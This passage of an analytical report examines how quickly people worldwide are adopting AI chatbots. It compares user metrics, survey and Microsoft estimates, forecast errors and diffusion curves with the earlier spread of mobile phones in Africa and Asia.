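Most other companies report monthly users, which gives a higher figure because it includes people who used the product only once or twice that month. Google said in October 2025 that its Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users, and Meta claimed 1 billion for its assistant in May 2025. The tracking firm Sensor Tower estimated that about 1 billion people opened the ChatGPT phone app in May 2026, according to Mentat's *A billion, with an asterisk* (2026). Adding these totals would count many people two or three times.

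Comparisons with older services mix measures in the same way. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) puts Facebook's time to a billion users at six years, and The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* puts it at eight and a half. The longer figure is right, since Facebook opened in February 2004 and announced its billionth user in October 2012. But Facebook was counting monthly users, while ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users, a stricter measure, in less than half the time.

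AI features inside other products make AI users even harder to count. Meta's assistant is in the search bars of WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, where people can start using it by accident. Google said in July 2025 that the AI summaries above its search results reached 2 billion people a month. Many of them never decided to use AI. A count that includes them mostly measures how many people search the web, but leaving them out misses people who read AI-written answers every day. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* warns that survey respondents asked about generative AI may not think of tools such as autocomplete.

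The loosest measure is whether someone has ever used AI. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) counts an American household as an adopter from its first recorded visit to ChatGPT on a home computer, even if the visits stop, because the household may have moved to a phone app. This definition suits a study of what changed after households started using ChatGPT, but the number of adopters it produces can never fall.

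### American surveys, computers and the internet

The best record of AI use by individuals comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 roughly every quarter since August 2024. The nine waves have had more than 40,000 respondents in total, weighted to represent the population. They ask employed people whether they use generative AI for their job and, separately, whether they use it outside the job. They count anyone who answers yes to either question as a user, however rarely that person uses it.

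Harvard Gazette (2024) reported Bick, Blandin and Deming's first estimate of the generative AI adoption rate as nearly 40 per cent. Their series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, now gives 44.6 per cent for that quarter, so they must have revised the estimate. The rate rises to 54.5 per cent a year later and 61.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

The newest wave of Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, from August 2026, shows slightly lower use, with 60.8 per cent of adults under 65 using generative AI and 40.5 per cent of workers using it for work. Workers spent 5.3 per cent of all working hours using it, down from the 6.3 per cent that FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports for the previous quarter. With about 4,500 people in a wave, a one-point fall in the share of users is within sampling error. The fall in hours is proportionally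 larger, but one wave isn't enough to show whether it is real. The Stanford lab notes that other surveys of work use disagree, with Gallup still finding a rise and Hartley and colleagues a decline.

The Stanford lab finds that nearly 90 per cent of AI users use the tools every week, but only about a quarter use them every day. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes use at work as "widespread but shallow", because in most occupations and tasks where AI is used, fewer than half of the workers use it.

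The survey also repeats questions that older government surveys asked about computers and the internet. The internet had reached 20 per cent of American adults after two years and the personal computer 20 per cent after three, the earliest date with data, so generative AI was about twice as widespread after a similar time. At work, it reached about 44 per cent in a third of the time that personal computers took. (That figure is above the 40.5 per cent for August, so it presumably comes from an earlier wave.)

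The comparison is sound, but it favors AI in one respect, because AI was cheaper to try. A personal computer in the early 1980s cost weeks of wages, and an early internet user needed a computer, a telephone line and a subscription. ChatGPT was free to anyone with a web browser, which nearly every American adult had by 2022, so people could try it without making a large purchase.

AI's fast spread also partly continues an old trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates in *After the ChatGPT Moment* that the time a successful technology needs to reach 70 per cent of American households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. It judges that AI is probably spreading faster than even that trend would predict.

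Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) compares the uptake of AI directly with that of mobile phones. In a survey held around New Year 2026, 64 per cent of American adults had used AI tools in the past month, and Verasight estimates that AI has spread about four times as fast as mobile phones did in the 1990s. American mobile customers in the 1990s paid about $70 a month, so price could account for much of the gap.

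Verasight's 64 per cent is also higher than the 57.9 per cent that Bick and colleagues found in the same quarter, probably because Verasight asked about "AI tools", which covers more than "generative AI". Its figure was higher even though it included people over 65, who use AI least. Across the countries in OECD data reported by CX Network, three-quarters of students used generative AI, compared with 41.1 per cent of people in work and 12.5 per cent of retired and other inactive people.

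### Who uses ChatGPT, and how many people use AI worldwide

In September 2025, Chatterji and other OpenAI researchers, with Deming, published the largest study of what people do with ChatGPT. It examined 1.5 million conversations from 2024 and 2025, according to First AI Movers' *ChatGPT 2025*. Nearly 80 per cent were about practical guidance, looking for information, or writing. In about half of the messages, users asked for advice or an explanation, and in 40 per cent they wanted ChatGPT to produce something.

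The study also shows how much the user base had changed since the first adopters. The share of users with typically feminine names rose from 37 per cent to 52 per cent by mid-2025, according to AllMind. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* shows women still in the majority in later data, which exclude under-18s and countries where ChatGPT doesn't operate, such as China. Use was growing more than four times as fast in low- and middle-income countries as in rich ones, but from a small base, and growth rates of that kind misled several readers of the African mobile figures.

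Microsoft publishes the only regular estimate of AI use worldwide. It defines a user as anyone who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* explains that the estimate starts from usage data collected by the company's own software, then adjusts for its share of devices in each country, internet access and population. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age population were users in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3 per cent. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 70.1 per cent, and the United States had 31.3 per cent.

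Microsoft's estimates look too low. Its 17.8 per cent of the world's roughly 5.3 billion people of working age is about 940 million. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users that February, and Microsoft was counting users of every assistant over three months. For the United States, Microsoft's figure is little more than half the survey estimate for the same quarter.

Part of the explanation may be that Microsoft measures use on Windows computers directly but has to infer most use on phones. Survey respondents who tried a chatbot once may also say that they use AI. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the measure leaves out AI built into other software, and that estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain. Microsoft's figures are probably better for following change than for counting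 people. Even allowing for some double-counting, ChatGPT and the assistants used in China together have well over a billion users.

### Forecasts that have come due

The earliest forecast came from OpenAI. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT opened, Reuters reported that the company was telling investors to expect revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. Press reports put its 2024 revenue at about $3.7 billion. OpenAI presumably made the forecast before it could see how many people would use ChatGPT, so, like Vodacom's first forecast, it predated the product that created the market.

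Later forecasters had two years of data and still guessed too low. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI, asked 421 people to forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the outcomes. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the latest month's revenue times twelve) was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

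Excessive doubt about AI can't explain this. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts of the models' abilities were also close. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they expected a score of 40 per cent, and the best model got 40.7.

Epoch AI attributes the miss partly to an outdated starting figure. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024, and the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. That was about 1.4 times the figure the forecasters had, and growth from there was about 1.4 times what their median implied, so each error accounts for about half of the miss. Portio's 2006 forecast for Africa had the same two errors.

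Many of the forecasters wrote that they were extending growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Nine people answered the same question in February 2025 on Metaculus, a platform that pools forecasts, and their median was $18.2 billion (Metaculus, *Sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues*, 2025). Half of their probability lay between $13.8 billion and $26.2 billion, and the outcome was above that range. A parallel question that stayed open all year reached an estimate of $29.8 billion, but its forecasters could see revenue figures as they came in.

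Forecasts about people have more often been too high. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that OpenAI meant to have 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It had about 800 million that October and 900 million in February, so it missed the target by 10 to 20 per cent and reached it seven months late. The first 3G service in Japan also reached its forecast number later than expected. The AI Digest forecasters expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

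AI revenue exceeded the forecasts, while the number of users fell short of OpenAI's target. At Grameenphone, the number of subscribers had exceeded its forecast by more than revenue did. The AI companies' newer revenue came largely from businesses and from existing users paying more. However, a company's target is a different kind of forecast from a survey median, and OpenAI had an incentive to announce an ambitious target.

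Experts have also forecast how intensively people will use AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. During 2025 the experts estimated that generative AI would assist 4 per cent of American working hours that year, 8 per cent in 2027 and 18 per cent in 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a small prediction market based on the panel's question.

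The panel's forecast for 2025 was a little low. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the share of hours rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 6.3 per cent in the spring of 2026, so it was probably about 5 per cent in 2025. How the later forecasts compare depends heavily on whether the latest data point is included. If the share kept growing at its rate up to the spring of 2026, about 28 per cent a year, it would reach 8 per cent in 2027 and 17 per cent in 2030, almost exactly what the panel expected. If the August figure of 5.3 per cent is the end point, growth is about 14 per cent a year and the share would be about 9 per cent in 2030.

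| Forecast | Date made | Outcome | Actual-to-forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: revenue of $1 billion in 2024 | Late 2022 | About $3.7 billion | 3.7 |
| AI Digest survey: $16 billion combined annualised revenue, end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | $30.4 billion | 1.9 |
| Metaculus: $18.2 billion, same question | February 2025 | $30.4 billion | 1.7 |
| OpenAI: 1 billion weekly users by end of 2025 | By 2025 | 800 to 900 million | 0.8 to 0.9 |
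| Expert panel: AI assists 4 per cent of US working hours in 2025 | 2025 | Probably about 5 per cent | About 1.3 |

These ratios are much smaller than Vodacom's 39 or Safaricom's 7.5, but the AI forecasts covered only a year or two. The AI Digest forecasters' ratio of 1.9 after one year is a larger annual error than any of the mobile companies made. Vodacom outgrew its plan by 45 per cent a year. If the AI Digest forecasters had been too low by the same factor every year for five years, the ratio would have been about 25.

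### A slowdown that ended

ChatGPT use seemed to be levelling off in late 2025. Aigazine's *ChatGPT weekly users hit 300 million as growth moderates* reported that Epoch AI's chart of weekly users was flattening, but left open whether the slowdown would last. OpenAI's announced totals show what happened next.

| Date | Weekly users | Average gain per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 300 million | |
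| Early August 2025 | 700 million | 50 million |
| Early October 2025 | 800 million | 50 million |
| End of February 2026 | 900 million | 21 million |
| End of July 2026 | 1 billion | 20 million |
| Early November 2026 | 1.2 billion | 65 million |

The gain in ChatGPT users fell by more than half for about ten months and then tripled. This looks like the "double peak" that Kelly found in mobile markets in 1996, but the evidence is thinner, because OpenAI announces round numbers when it chooses and its competitors gained users during the slow months. Fry said the last 200 million users had arrived in two months. If so, ChatGPT barely grew in August and then added 100 million users a month, some of whom may have been students returning from holidays.

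The dip would still have made a fitted curve's forecast too low. The three counts from October 2025 to July 2026 are about five months apart, and the logistic curve through them has a ceiling of 1.8 billion. It gives 1.06 billion for early November, only three months after the last of those counts, but the actual figure was 13 per cent higher. No logistic curve can fit the counts once November is included, because percentage growth has sped up.

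Analysts who looked beyond the recent counts forecast much higher use. In November 2025 the bank HSBC forecast that 44 per cent of the world's adults would be using OpenAI's products by 2030, up from 10 per cent (Lichtenberg 2025, *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*). According to Fudzilla, HSBC projected an S-curve reaching 3 billion users, and the 44 per cent refers to adults outside China. But 3 billion is 44 per cent of about 6.8 billion, which is the whole population outside China, including children. It would be well over half of the adults outside China.

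To meet HSBC's forecast, ChatGPT would have to add about 35 million weekly users a month from October 2025 to the end of 2030. It has added an average of about 31 million a month so far. The forecast implies growth of about 29 per cent a year, and ChatGPT has grown by about 45 per cent a year. OpenAI is therefore either a little behind the forecast or well ahead of it, depending on whether one expects a constant number of new users or a constant growth rate. The ITU's 2004 scenarios for Africa could be read in the same two ways, and the mobile market there kept to the constant growth rate for another five years.

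OpenAI's own projection for 2030 was lower, at 2.6 billion weekly users, of whom at least 8.5 per cent would pay, according to Malik's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Reportedly Sees 220M Paying ChatGPT Users By 2030*. Reaching that total from 800 million takes about 29 million new users a month, little more than half the pace of 2025, so the company expected a sharp slowdown, as Portio did for Africa in 2006. The paying share is already close to the projected level, four years early, at 8.3 per cent (100 million of 1.2 billion).

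AI use has less room to exceed forecasts than mobile phone use had in Africa, which favours the more cautious forecasts. Three billion weekly AI users would be about six in ten of the roughly 5 billion people outside China who use the internet, whereas the ITU's high scenario for Africa in 2010 was well under half of the people there already living within range of a mobile signal.

### Curves fitted to AI use

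Few researchers have fitted a diffusion curve to the number of people who use AI. Most of the curves published so far describe related measures, such as use by firms or the supply of models.

*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fits a logistic curve to nine annual results from McKinsey's survey of companies, from 2017 to 2025. The estimated speed is 0.25, or growth of about 28 per cent a year while a market is far from its ceiling. The curve explains 70 per cent of the variation, a poor fit for a series that mostly rises. For AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, the paper sets the speed at 0.85 by judgement, or growth of 134 per cent a year. Over five years, a small market would grow to 3.5 times its size at the first speed and 70 times at the second, so nearly all of the forecast depends on that judgement.

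*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) proposes a mathematical framework for the adoption of AI agents. It describes a user who first tries a novel chatbot, then gets help inside software they already use, and finally hands tasks to an agent that plans and acts. In the framework, greater reliability, a closer fit with existing tools and the ability to act each raise adoption. If use grows in these stages, counts from the chatbot stage are a poor guide to where it will level off.

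The clearest published ceiling for AI is for its availability. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many people spoke a language covered by at least one ready-made conversational model in each year from 2020 to 2024. It fits Gompertz curves to this series and to mobile phones, personal computers and electric cars. The other technologies began slowly and followed the usual S-shape, but the curve for AI starts at about 40 per cent of its ceiling, because developers train one model in hundreds of languages at once.

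Occhini and colleagues use language coverage as a stand-in for AI adoption, but it is more like network coverage. Mobile internet networks now cover most Africans, and most of those covered don't use them. Fast, early growth in language coverage is therefore weak evidence of how many speakers will use AI.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single curve sets the ceiling too low for a technology that keeps gaining new abilities, so it uses three overlapping logistic curves, for older machine learning, generative AI and autonomous systems. The history of mobile phone adoption supports the objection to a single curve. But the index assumes the three ceilings, at 4, 3.5 and 2.5 points on a ten-point scale of how far a firm has changed, and forecasters adding a second curve for mobile phones would have had to guess its ceiling in the same way.

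Forecasts made early in a technology's spread can have large errors. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted the Bass model to early sales of home solar panels and checked it against later quarters. Its average error was 47 per cent, compared with 16 per cent over the same quarters for a model of how individual households weigh the cost of buying now against waiting.

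The exercise done with the Indian subscription counts can also be done with the American survey of AI use. The table gives, for each of three successive end dates, the ceiling of the logistic curve that passes through three survey waves nine months apart.

| Last wave used | Share of adults under 65 using generative AI | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | 57.9 per cent | 73 per cent |
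| Second quarter of 2026 | 61.8 per cent | 84 per cent |
| August 2026 | 60.8 per cent | 66 per cent |

Changing one survey wave by a few points moves the estimated ceiling by 11 to 18 points. Most of that movement could be sampling error, which fitting all nine waves would reduce. The 66 per cent ceiling need not worry anyone planning for more users, because in 2007 India passed the ceiling estimated from its 2005 data.

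Forecasts of this measure can't be too low by as much as the mobile forecasts were, however. Already 61 per cent of American adults under 65 use generative AI, so the share can grow to at most about 1.6 times its current level. Large errors are still possible for measures that are small now, such as the share of working hours spent using AI (5.3 per cent), the share of ChatGPT users who pay (one in twelve), and the share of people in poor countries who use AI at all.

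## Whether the conditions behind the mobile boom hold for AI

Few people in poor countries use AI yet, so forecasts of their use could still be too low by as much as the mobile forecasts were. Mobile phones spread faster than forecast because several causes of growth reinforced each other. Some of those causes also apply to personal use of AI, but other conditions now work against it.

| Condition | Mobile phones in Africa and Asia | Personal use of AI |
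|---|---|---|
| Entry price | A handset and a prepaid card | Nothing, for people already online |
| Cost of supply | Less than half that of a fixed line | Falls about 13-fold a year for a given benchmark score |
| Competition | Came country by country, with new licences | Came to most countries at once |
| Unmet demand | People without a fixed line | People without a doctor, teacher or adviser |
| Network effects | Strong | Weak |
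| What users need first | A signal and a way to charge the phone | Those, plus an internet device, data and a language the model handles well |

### What a first user has to pay

For people already online, AI costs less to start using than mobile phones did. In 2000 a new Safaricom customer had to buy a handset and airtime before making a call. Someone who already has a smartphone and a data plan can use ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta's assistant for free.

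Paid plans are much harder to afford. ChatGPT Plus, the standard subscription, opened at $20 a month in 2023. The handset prices that Okeleke and colleagues reported imply that GDP per head in sub-Saharan Africa is about $150 a month, so the subscription would take 13 per cent of it, compared with about 0.3 per cent in the United States. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, in India for 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month. That is roughly 2 per cent of India's monthly GDP per head, within the range that Kalba found people in emerging markets spending on mobile service. But subscribers also have to pay for phone service.

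Free use therefore matters more in Africa and Asia than elsewhere, and someone has to pay for it. OpenAI began selling advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users. That is less than $1 a year per user, or about 8 cents a month. Mobile operators had a much larger hidden subsidy. By Kalba's figures, a customer who spent very little but received many calls could bring in $9 to $27 a month in termination fees.

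Advertising revenue per user will probably rise, since the business is new and, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, had reached only 89 countries by October. But advertisers pay less to reach people who have little to spend, so a free user in Kenya will probably bring in much less than one in Germany.

Subscribers, business customers and investors help cover OpenAI's cost of serving free users. If that money ran short, OpenAI could cut the number of free messages or give free users a weaker model without announcing a price rise. People who can't afford a subscription would lose the most. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses and could probably keep their assistants free for longer.

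### Falling costs and rival suppliers

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an answer that costs a cent to produce today would cost less than a tenth of a cent in a year. The prices of handsets and network equipment fell far more slowly.

Free users already pay nothing, though, so this fall helps them only indirectly, by making free service cheaper to provide. AI companies also spend part of the saving on newer models that do more computing for each answer, so the cost of serving one person probably falls by much less than 13-fold. And the price of smartphones, which keeps most Africans offline, has been rising with the price of memory chips.

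Competition reached mobile markets one at a time, because each new operator needed a licence, spectrum and masts. An AI company can serve a new country over the existing internet unless the government blocks it or the company chooses not to operate there. Two of the five most popular AI tools of 2025, DeepSeek and Grok, were new entrants, according to a World Bank working paper that a Chinese site reposted as *到底谁在使用人工智能？*. Entering the market was easier than taking customers from ChatGPT, which still had 77 per cent of the traffic to the top 60 tools in April 2025.

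Gruber and Verboven found that competition strongly speeds up mobile phone adoption when it first arrives but has only a weak effect afterwards. If AI is similar, it has already had most of this boost. In 2003 about a dozen African countries still had a mobile monopoly, so a forecaster could expect growth there to speed up once competition arrived. Few countries still lack competition in AI, although more competition between local mobile operators could still make data cheaper.

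Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give users some protection if the free services get worse. Developers have also adapted open models to local needs. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) cites SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages and Latam-GPT for Latin America. But the report finds that the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020.

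### Scarce experts and missing telephone lines

The World Bank's main argument for AI in poor countries resembles the argument for mobile phones in places without fixed lines. These countries have too few doctors, agricultural advisers and skilled officials, and training more can take generations. AI could supply some of that expertise much sooner.

A chatbot replaces a doctor less fully than a mobile phone replaced a landline. People on Kenya's waiting list for landlines wanted a telephone, and a mobile phone met that need, often more conveniently. A sick person may need an examination, a prescription or an operation, but a chatbot can only give advice. That advice may still be valuable where the nearest doctor is a day's travel away.

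Some of the best examples also don't require people to use AI themselves. In the Indian state of Telangana, forecasts from an AI weather system led some smallholders to spend up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560. The World Bank notes that the gains seen in public services so far come largely from this kind of predictive AI. In health care, the Bank found that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI measure its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care.

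Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, found that use of Claude for coursework is highest in the countries with the lowest GDP per head, although its most common use overall is work. A shortage of teachers and textbooks could explain this, but students could also make up an unusually large share of users in those countries because few other people there are online and comfortable in English.

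People in poor countries have less reason to use AI at work. Generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income ones, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). The lower share means that fewer workers there do the writing and analysis at which chatbots are most useful, whereas mobile phones were as useful to market traders as to accountants.

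### Using AI alone

A telephone is useless to someone whose friends and customers don't have one, and each new owner makes it more useful to the others. Chatbots have little of this effect, because the first person in a village to use one gets the same answers as the thousandth.

In the Bass model, AI should have a higher p (adoption without outside example) than mobile phones and perhaps a lower q (imitation). Such a technology starts fast, as AI has, because it does not need a critical mass of users. It also has less of the self-reinforcing growth that made mobile markets speed up when forecasters expected them to slow down. People still copy each other, though. A student who sees a classmate finish an essay in ten minutes will probably try the same tool.

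Feedback in AI favours languages that are already ahead. Models learn from text, so a language with many writers online gets better models, which attract more speakers. The network effect of telephones, by contrast, helped latecomers, who joined a network that was already large.

### Smartphones, data and electricity

Mobile networks made up for Africa's lack of fixed lines, but AI depends on those networks too, and most Africans don't use the internet on them. In 2004 ten times as many Africans lived within range of a mobile signal as had a subscription, so the number of subscribers could grow tenfold before coverage became the limit. In the Global South as a whole, 65.7 per cent of people now use the internet and 15.4 per cent of those of working age use AI, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which leaves room for AI use to grow roughly fourfold.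 The limit is much lower in Africa, where only 28 per cent of people use mobile internet, and that share has risen slowly.

AI might raise the limit by giving people a new reason to go online. The GSMA hopes that voice assistants in African languages will bring in people who don't read English or French. So far, the industry has mostly tried to raise the limit by making phones more affordable. In South Africa, MTN's mobile money service lets customers rent a smartphone for 10 rand a day until they own it. It uses their mobile money history instead of a credit check to assess whether they can pay. Ethio Telecom sells 4G phones from about $17, less than half the median price of an entry-level smartphone in sub-Saharan Africa. The phones store files in the cloud, so they need less memory, which has become expensive.

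Data costs matter less for AI than for video, because a written answer takes up only a few kilobytes. Speaking to an assistant uses much more data, which is a problem for people who need speech because they can't read. According to the World Bank, nearly nine in ten 10-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa can't read a simple text.

A lack of electricity slowed the spread of mobile phones less than planners might have expected, because people charged them from car batteries and solar panels. A basic phone can run for days on one charge, but a smartphone in regular use needs charging about once a day. By Microsoft's figures, 11 per cent of people in the Global South have no electricity, and the World Bank reports that nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack a reliable supply.

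### Languages

A telephone carries any language, so Nigerians could speak Yoruba on MTN's network from its first day, but a chatbot handles Yoruba only as well as its training allows.

AI models have quickly caught up with their English performance in other widely spoken languages. On a standard knowledge test, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, scored 70 per cent in English and 50 per cent in Japanese, according to Microsoft. GPT-4o narrowed the gap to 9 points in 2024, and a year later GPT-5 scored 85 to 87 per cent in both languages on a harder test. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 34 per cent in Japan and by 43 per cent in South Korea, where use surged after the release of GPT-5. Microsoft attributes much of this growth to better language skills. But Japan also had new national AI policies, and ChatGPT gained a popular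 image generator in spring 2025.

Comparing countries also suggests that language matters. South Africa and Thailand have similar incomes per head. In the first quarter of 2026, 23.1 per cent of working-age South Africans used AI, according to Microsoft figures reported by IT-Online (2026). In Thailand it was 12.4 per cent, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Part of the reason is probably that many South Africans read English. South Africa was even slightly ahead of Japan, where the share was 22.5 per cent. But Microsoft's estimates rely heavily on data from Windows computers, and South Africans who own such computers are richer than average, so the South African figure may be too high.

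African languages are far behind. Microsoft's comparison with English covers 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and omits almost all of Africa's 2,000 or more. In February 2026 Google released recordings for training speech models in 27 African languages, spoken by more than 100 million people, about 7 per cent of Africans. Six large operators are working with researchers on African language models, and one partner, MeetKai Zambia, helped build an open Swahili model that can browse and translate web pages.

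An AI tool can work in the local language and still not suit local conditions. The World Bank reports that a tool trained on medical data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. Even so, most people on ChatGPT's consumer plans now write to it in a language other than English, according to *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (Southern, 2026).

### Foreign suppliers and distrust

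A few companies in a handful of countries build the most advanced models, and the World Bank expects them to spend more on AI infrastructure in 2026 than the GDP of many countries. Africa's mobile operators also depended on foreign suppliers for their GSM equipment. But Safaricom owned a base station once it had paid for it, and the manufacturer had no say in the price of a call. An AI company can change its prices or leave a country at any time. This hasn't slowed personal use much so far, but it makes the free services less dependable than they look.

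Distrust of AI is unlikely to be a major obstacle in Africa and Asia. The World Bank finds worries about jobs, bias and privacy mainly in the United States, Europe and Latin America, and about 61 per cent of American adults under 65 use generative AI anyway. Microsoft cites surveys showing positive attitudes to AI in Thailand and Turkey. In Africa, fear of fraud and harassment probably matters more, because it keeps some people, especially women, off the internet.

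### Catching up or falling behind

Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who used generative AI, shown in the table, allow the clearest test of whether poorer countries are catching up. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
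|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 per cent | 13.1 per cent | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 per cent | 14.1 per cent | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 per cent | 15.4 per cent | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 per cent | 16.2 per cent | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft concludes that the gap is widening, and in percentage points it is. But by that measure Africa also fell further behind Europe during the mobile boom. Europe had about 36 mobile connections per 100 people in 2000 and Africa had 2, a gap of 34. By 2012 Europe had 135 and Africa had 68, so the gap had nearly doubled to 67. Over the same years, Europe went from having nearly twenty times as many connections per person as Africa to having twice as many.

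The ratio is therefore a better test, and for AI it has barely moved. Use grew by 26 per cent in the North and 24 per cent in the South over the whole period. If the South continued at that pace, it would reach the North's early 2025 level in about early 2028. That three-year lag is short by the standards of earlier technologies, but it isn't shrinking.

The South's average also hides a difference between Asia and Africa. Of the fifteen economies where AI use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, twelve are in Asia, including Laos, Mongolia, Vietnam and Cambodia, and none is in Africa.

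OpenAI's data are more hopeful. *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026) finds that countries with low ChatGPT use per head are gradually catching up with the early adopters, and Southern reports that growth has been fastest in Africa and Asia. OpenAI counts phone users directly, so its data may include African growth that Microsoft's estimates miss. But it counts only its own users, so if people in rich countries are moving to Claude or Gemini, poorer countries can catch up in ChatGPT use without catching up in AI use overall.

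The World Bank working paper on web traffic found high-income countries "pulling decisively ahead" in 2025. Traffic rises when existing users visit more often, so it partly measures how heavily people use AI.

### Use and income

AI use rises with national income, as telephone ownership does on the Jipp curve. In the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index*, Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the world's working-age population. The ratio was 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria.

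Anthropic found that a 1 per cent higher GDP per head goes with a 0.7 per cent higher score on its index of Claude use per person. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the income should have about a fifth of the use per person, so poorer countries use more Claude for each dollar of GDP. Kalba found something similar for mobile phones.

The same rule gives a rough test for single countries. GDP per head is about $1,100 in Nigeria and $2,700 in India, so Nigeria should use Claude about half as much per person as India does, but the actual figure is about three-quarters. Indonesia, at about $4,900, should use it about 1.5 times as much as India and uses it 1.3 times as much. Nigerians therefore use Claude more than expected from their income, at least compared with people in these two Asian countries. English may help explain this too. But Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT, and many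 are programmers, so they may not resemble AI users in general.

The Philippines is another country where use is high for its income. *ChatGPT hits 1 billion users monthly Philippines 6th* (Daily Tribune, 2026) reports a survey that ranked it sixth in the world for ChatGPT use, with 42.4 per cent of internet users aged 16 and over using it. The survey left out people who are offline, who are mostly poorer, so it shows how many Filipinos use ChatGPT once they have a connection.

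Income seems to matter more for how much people use AI than for whether they use it. Average income in the Global North is several times that in the Global South, but by Microsoft's count the share of people who use AI is only 1.8 times as high. Claude use per person varies far more, and is more than ten times as high in Canada as in India. Comin and Mestieri found the same pattern across older technologies.

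Income isn't the only cause of differences in intensity either. George Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (OpenAI, 2026) compared more than 70 countries with the highest ChatGPT use and found that income alone didn't explain why people in some of them used three times as much of its advanced reasoning as people in others.

Anthropic estimated in January 2026 that Claude use per person would even out across American states in two to five years if recent trends continued. The states share a language, the same prices and good networks, and their incomes differ much less than those of countries. Convergence among them would be consistent with the idea that these conditions, rather than time alone, determine who catches up.

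### The case for leapfrogging and the case against

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, has called AI a lifeline for developing economies and argues that they can benefit from it without large models or big data centres (Asharq Al-Awsat, *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*, 2026). African countries likewise benefited from mobile phones without needing to manufacture them. The World Bank also argues that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century.

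Its evidence that AI is spreading quickly is that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, while middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. That is very fast, but middle-income countries have about 6 billion people and high-income countries about 1.4 billion. If nearly all the remaining traffic came from high-income countries, their use per person was about four times as high, or about three times if China, where ChatGPT isn't available, is left out. The comparison with earlier technologies also favors ChatGPT, because it arrived over an internet that had already taken 20 years to spread.

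Anthropic has warned that AI could repeat the history of electrification and the combustion engine, which brought enormous growth but also widened the gap in living standards between countries. The company is concerned that productivity gains will go mainly to the economies that use AI most, as Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) reports. Microsoft expects AI's benefits to remain uneven until poorer countries have reliable electricity, internet access and digital skills.

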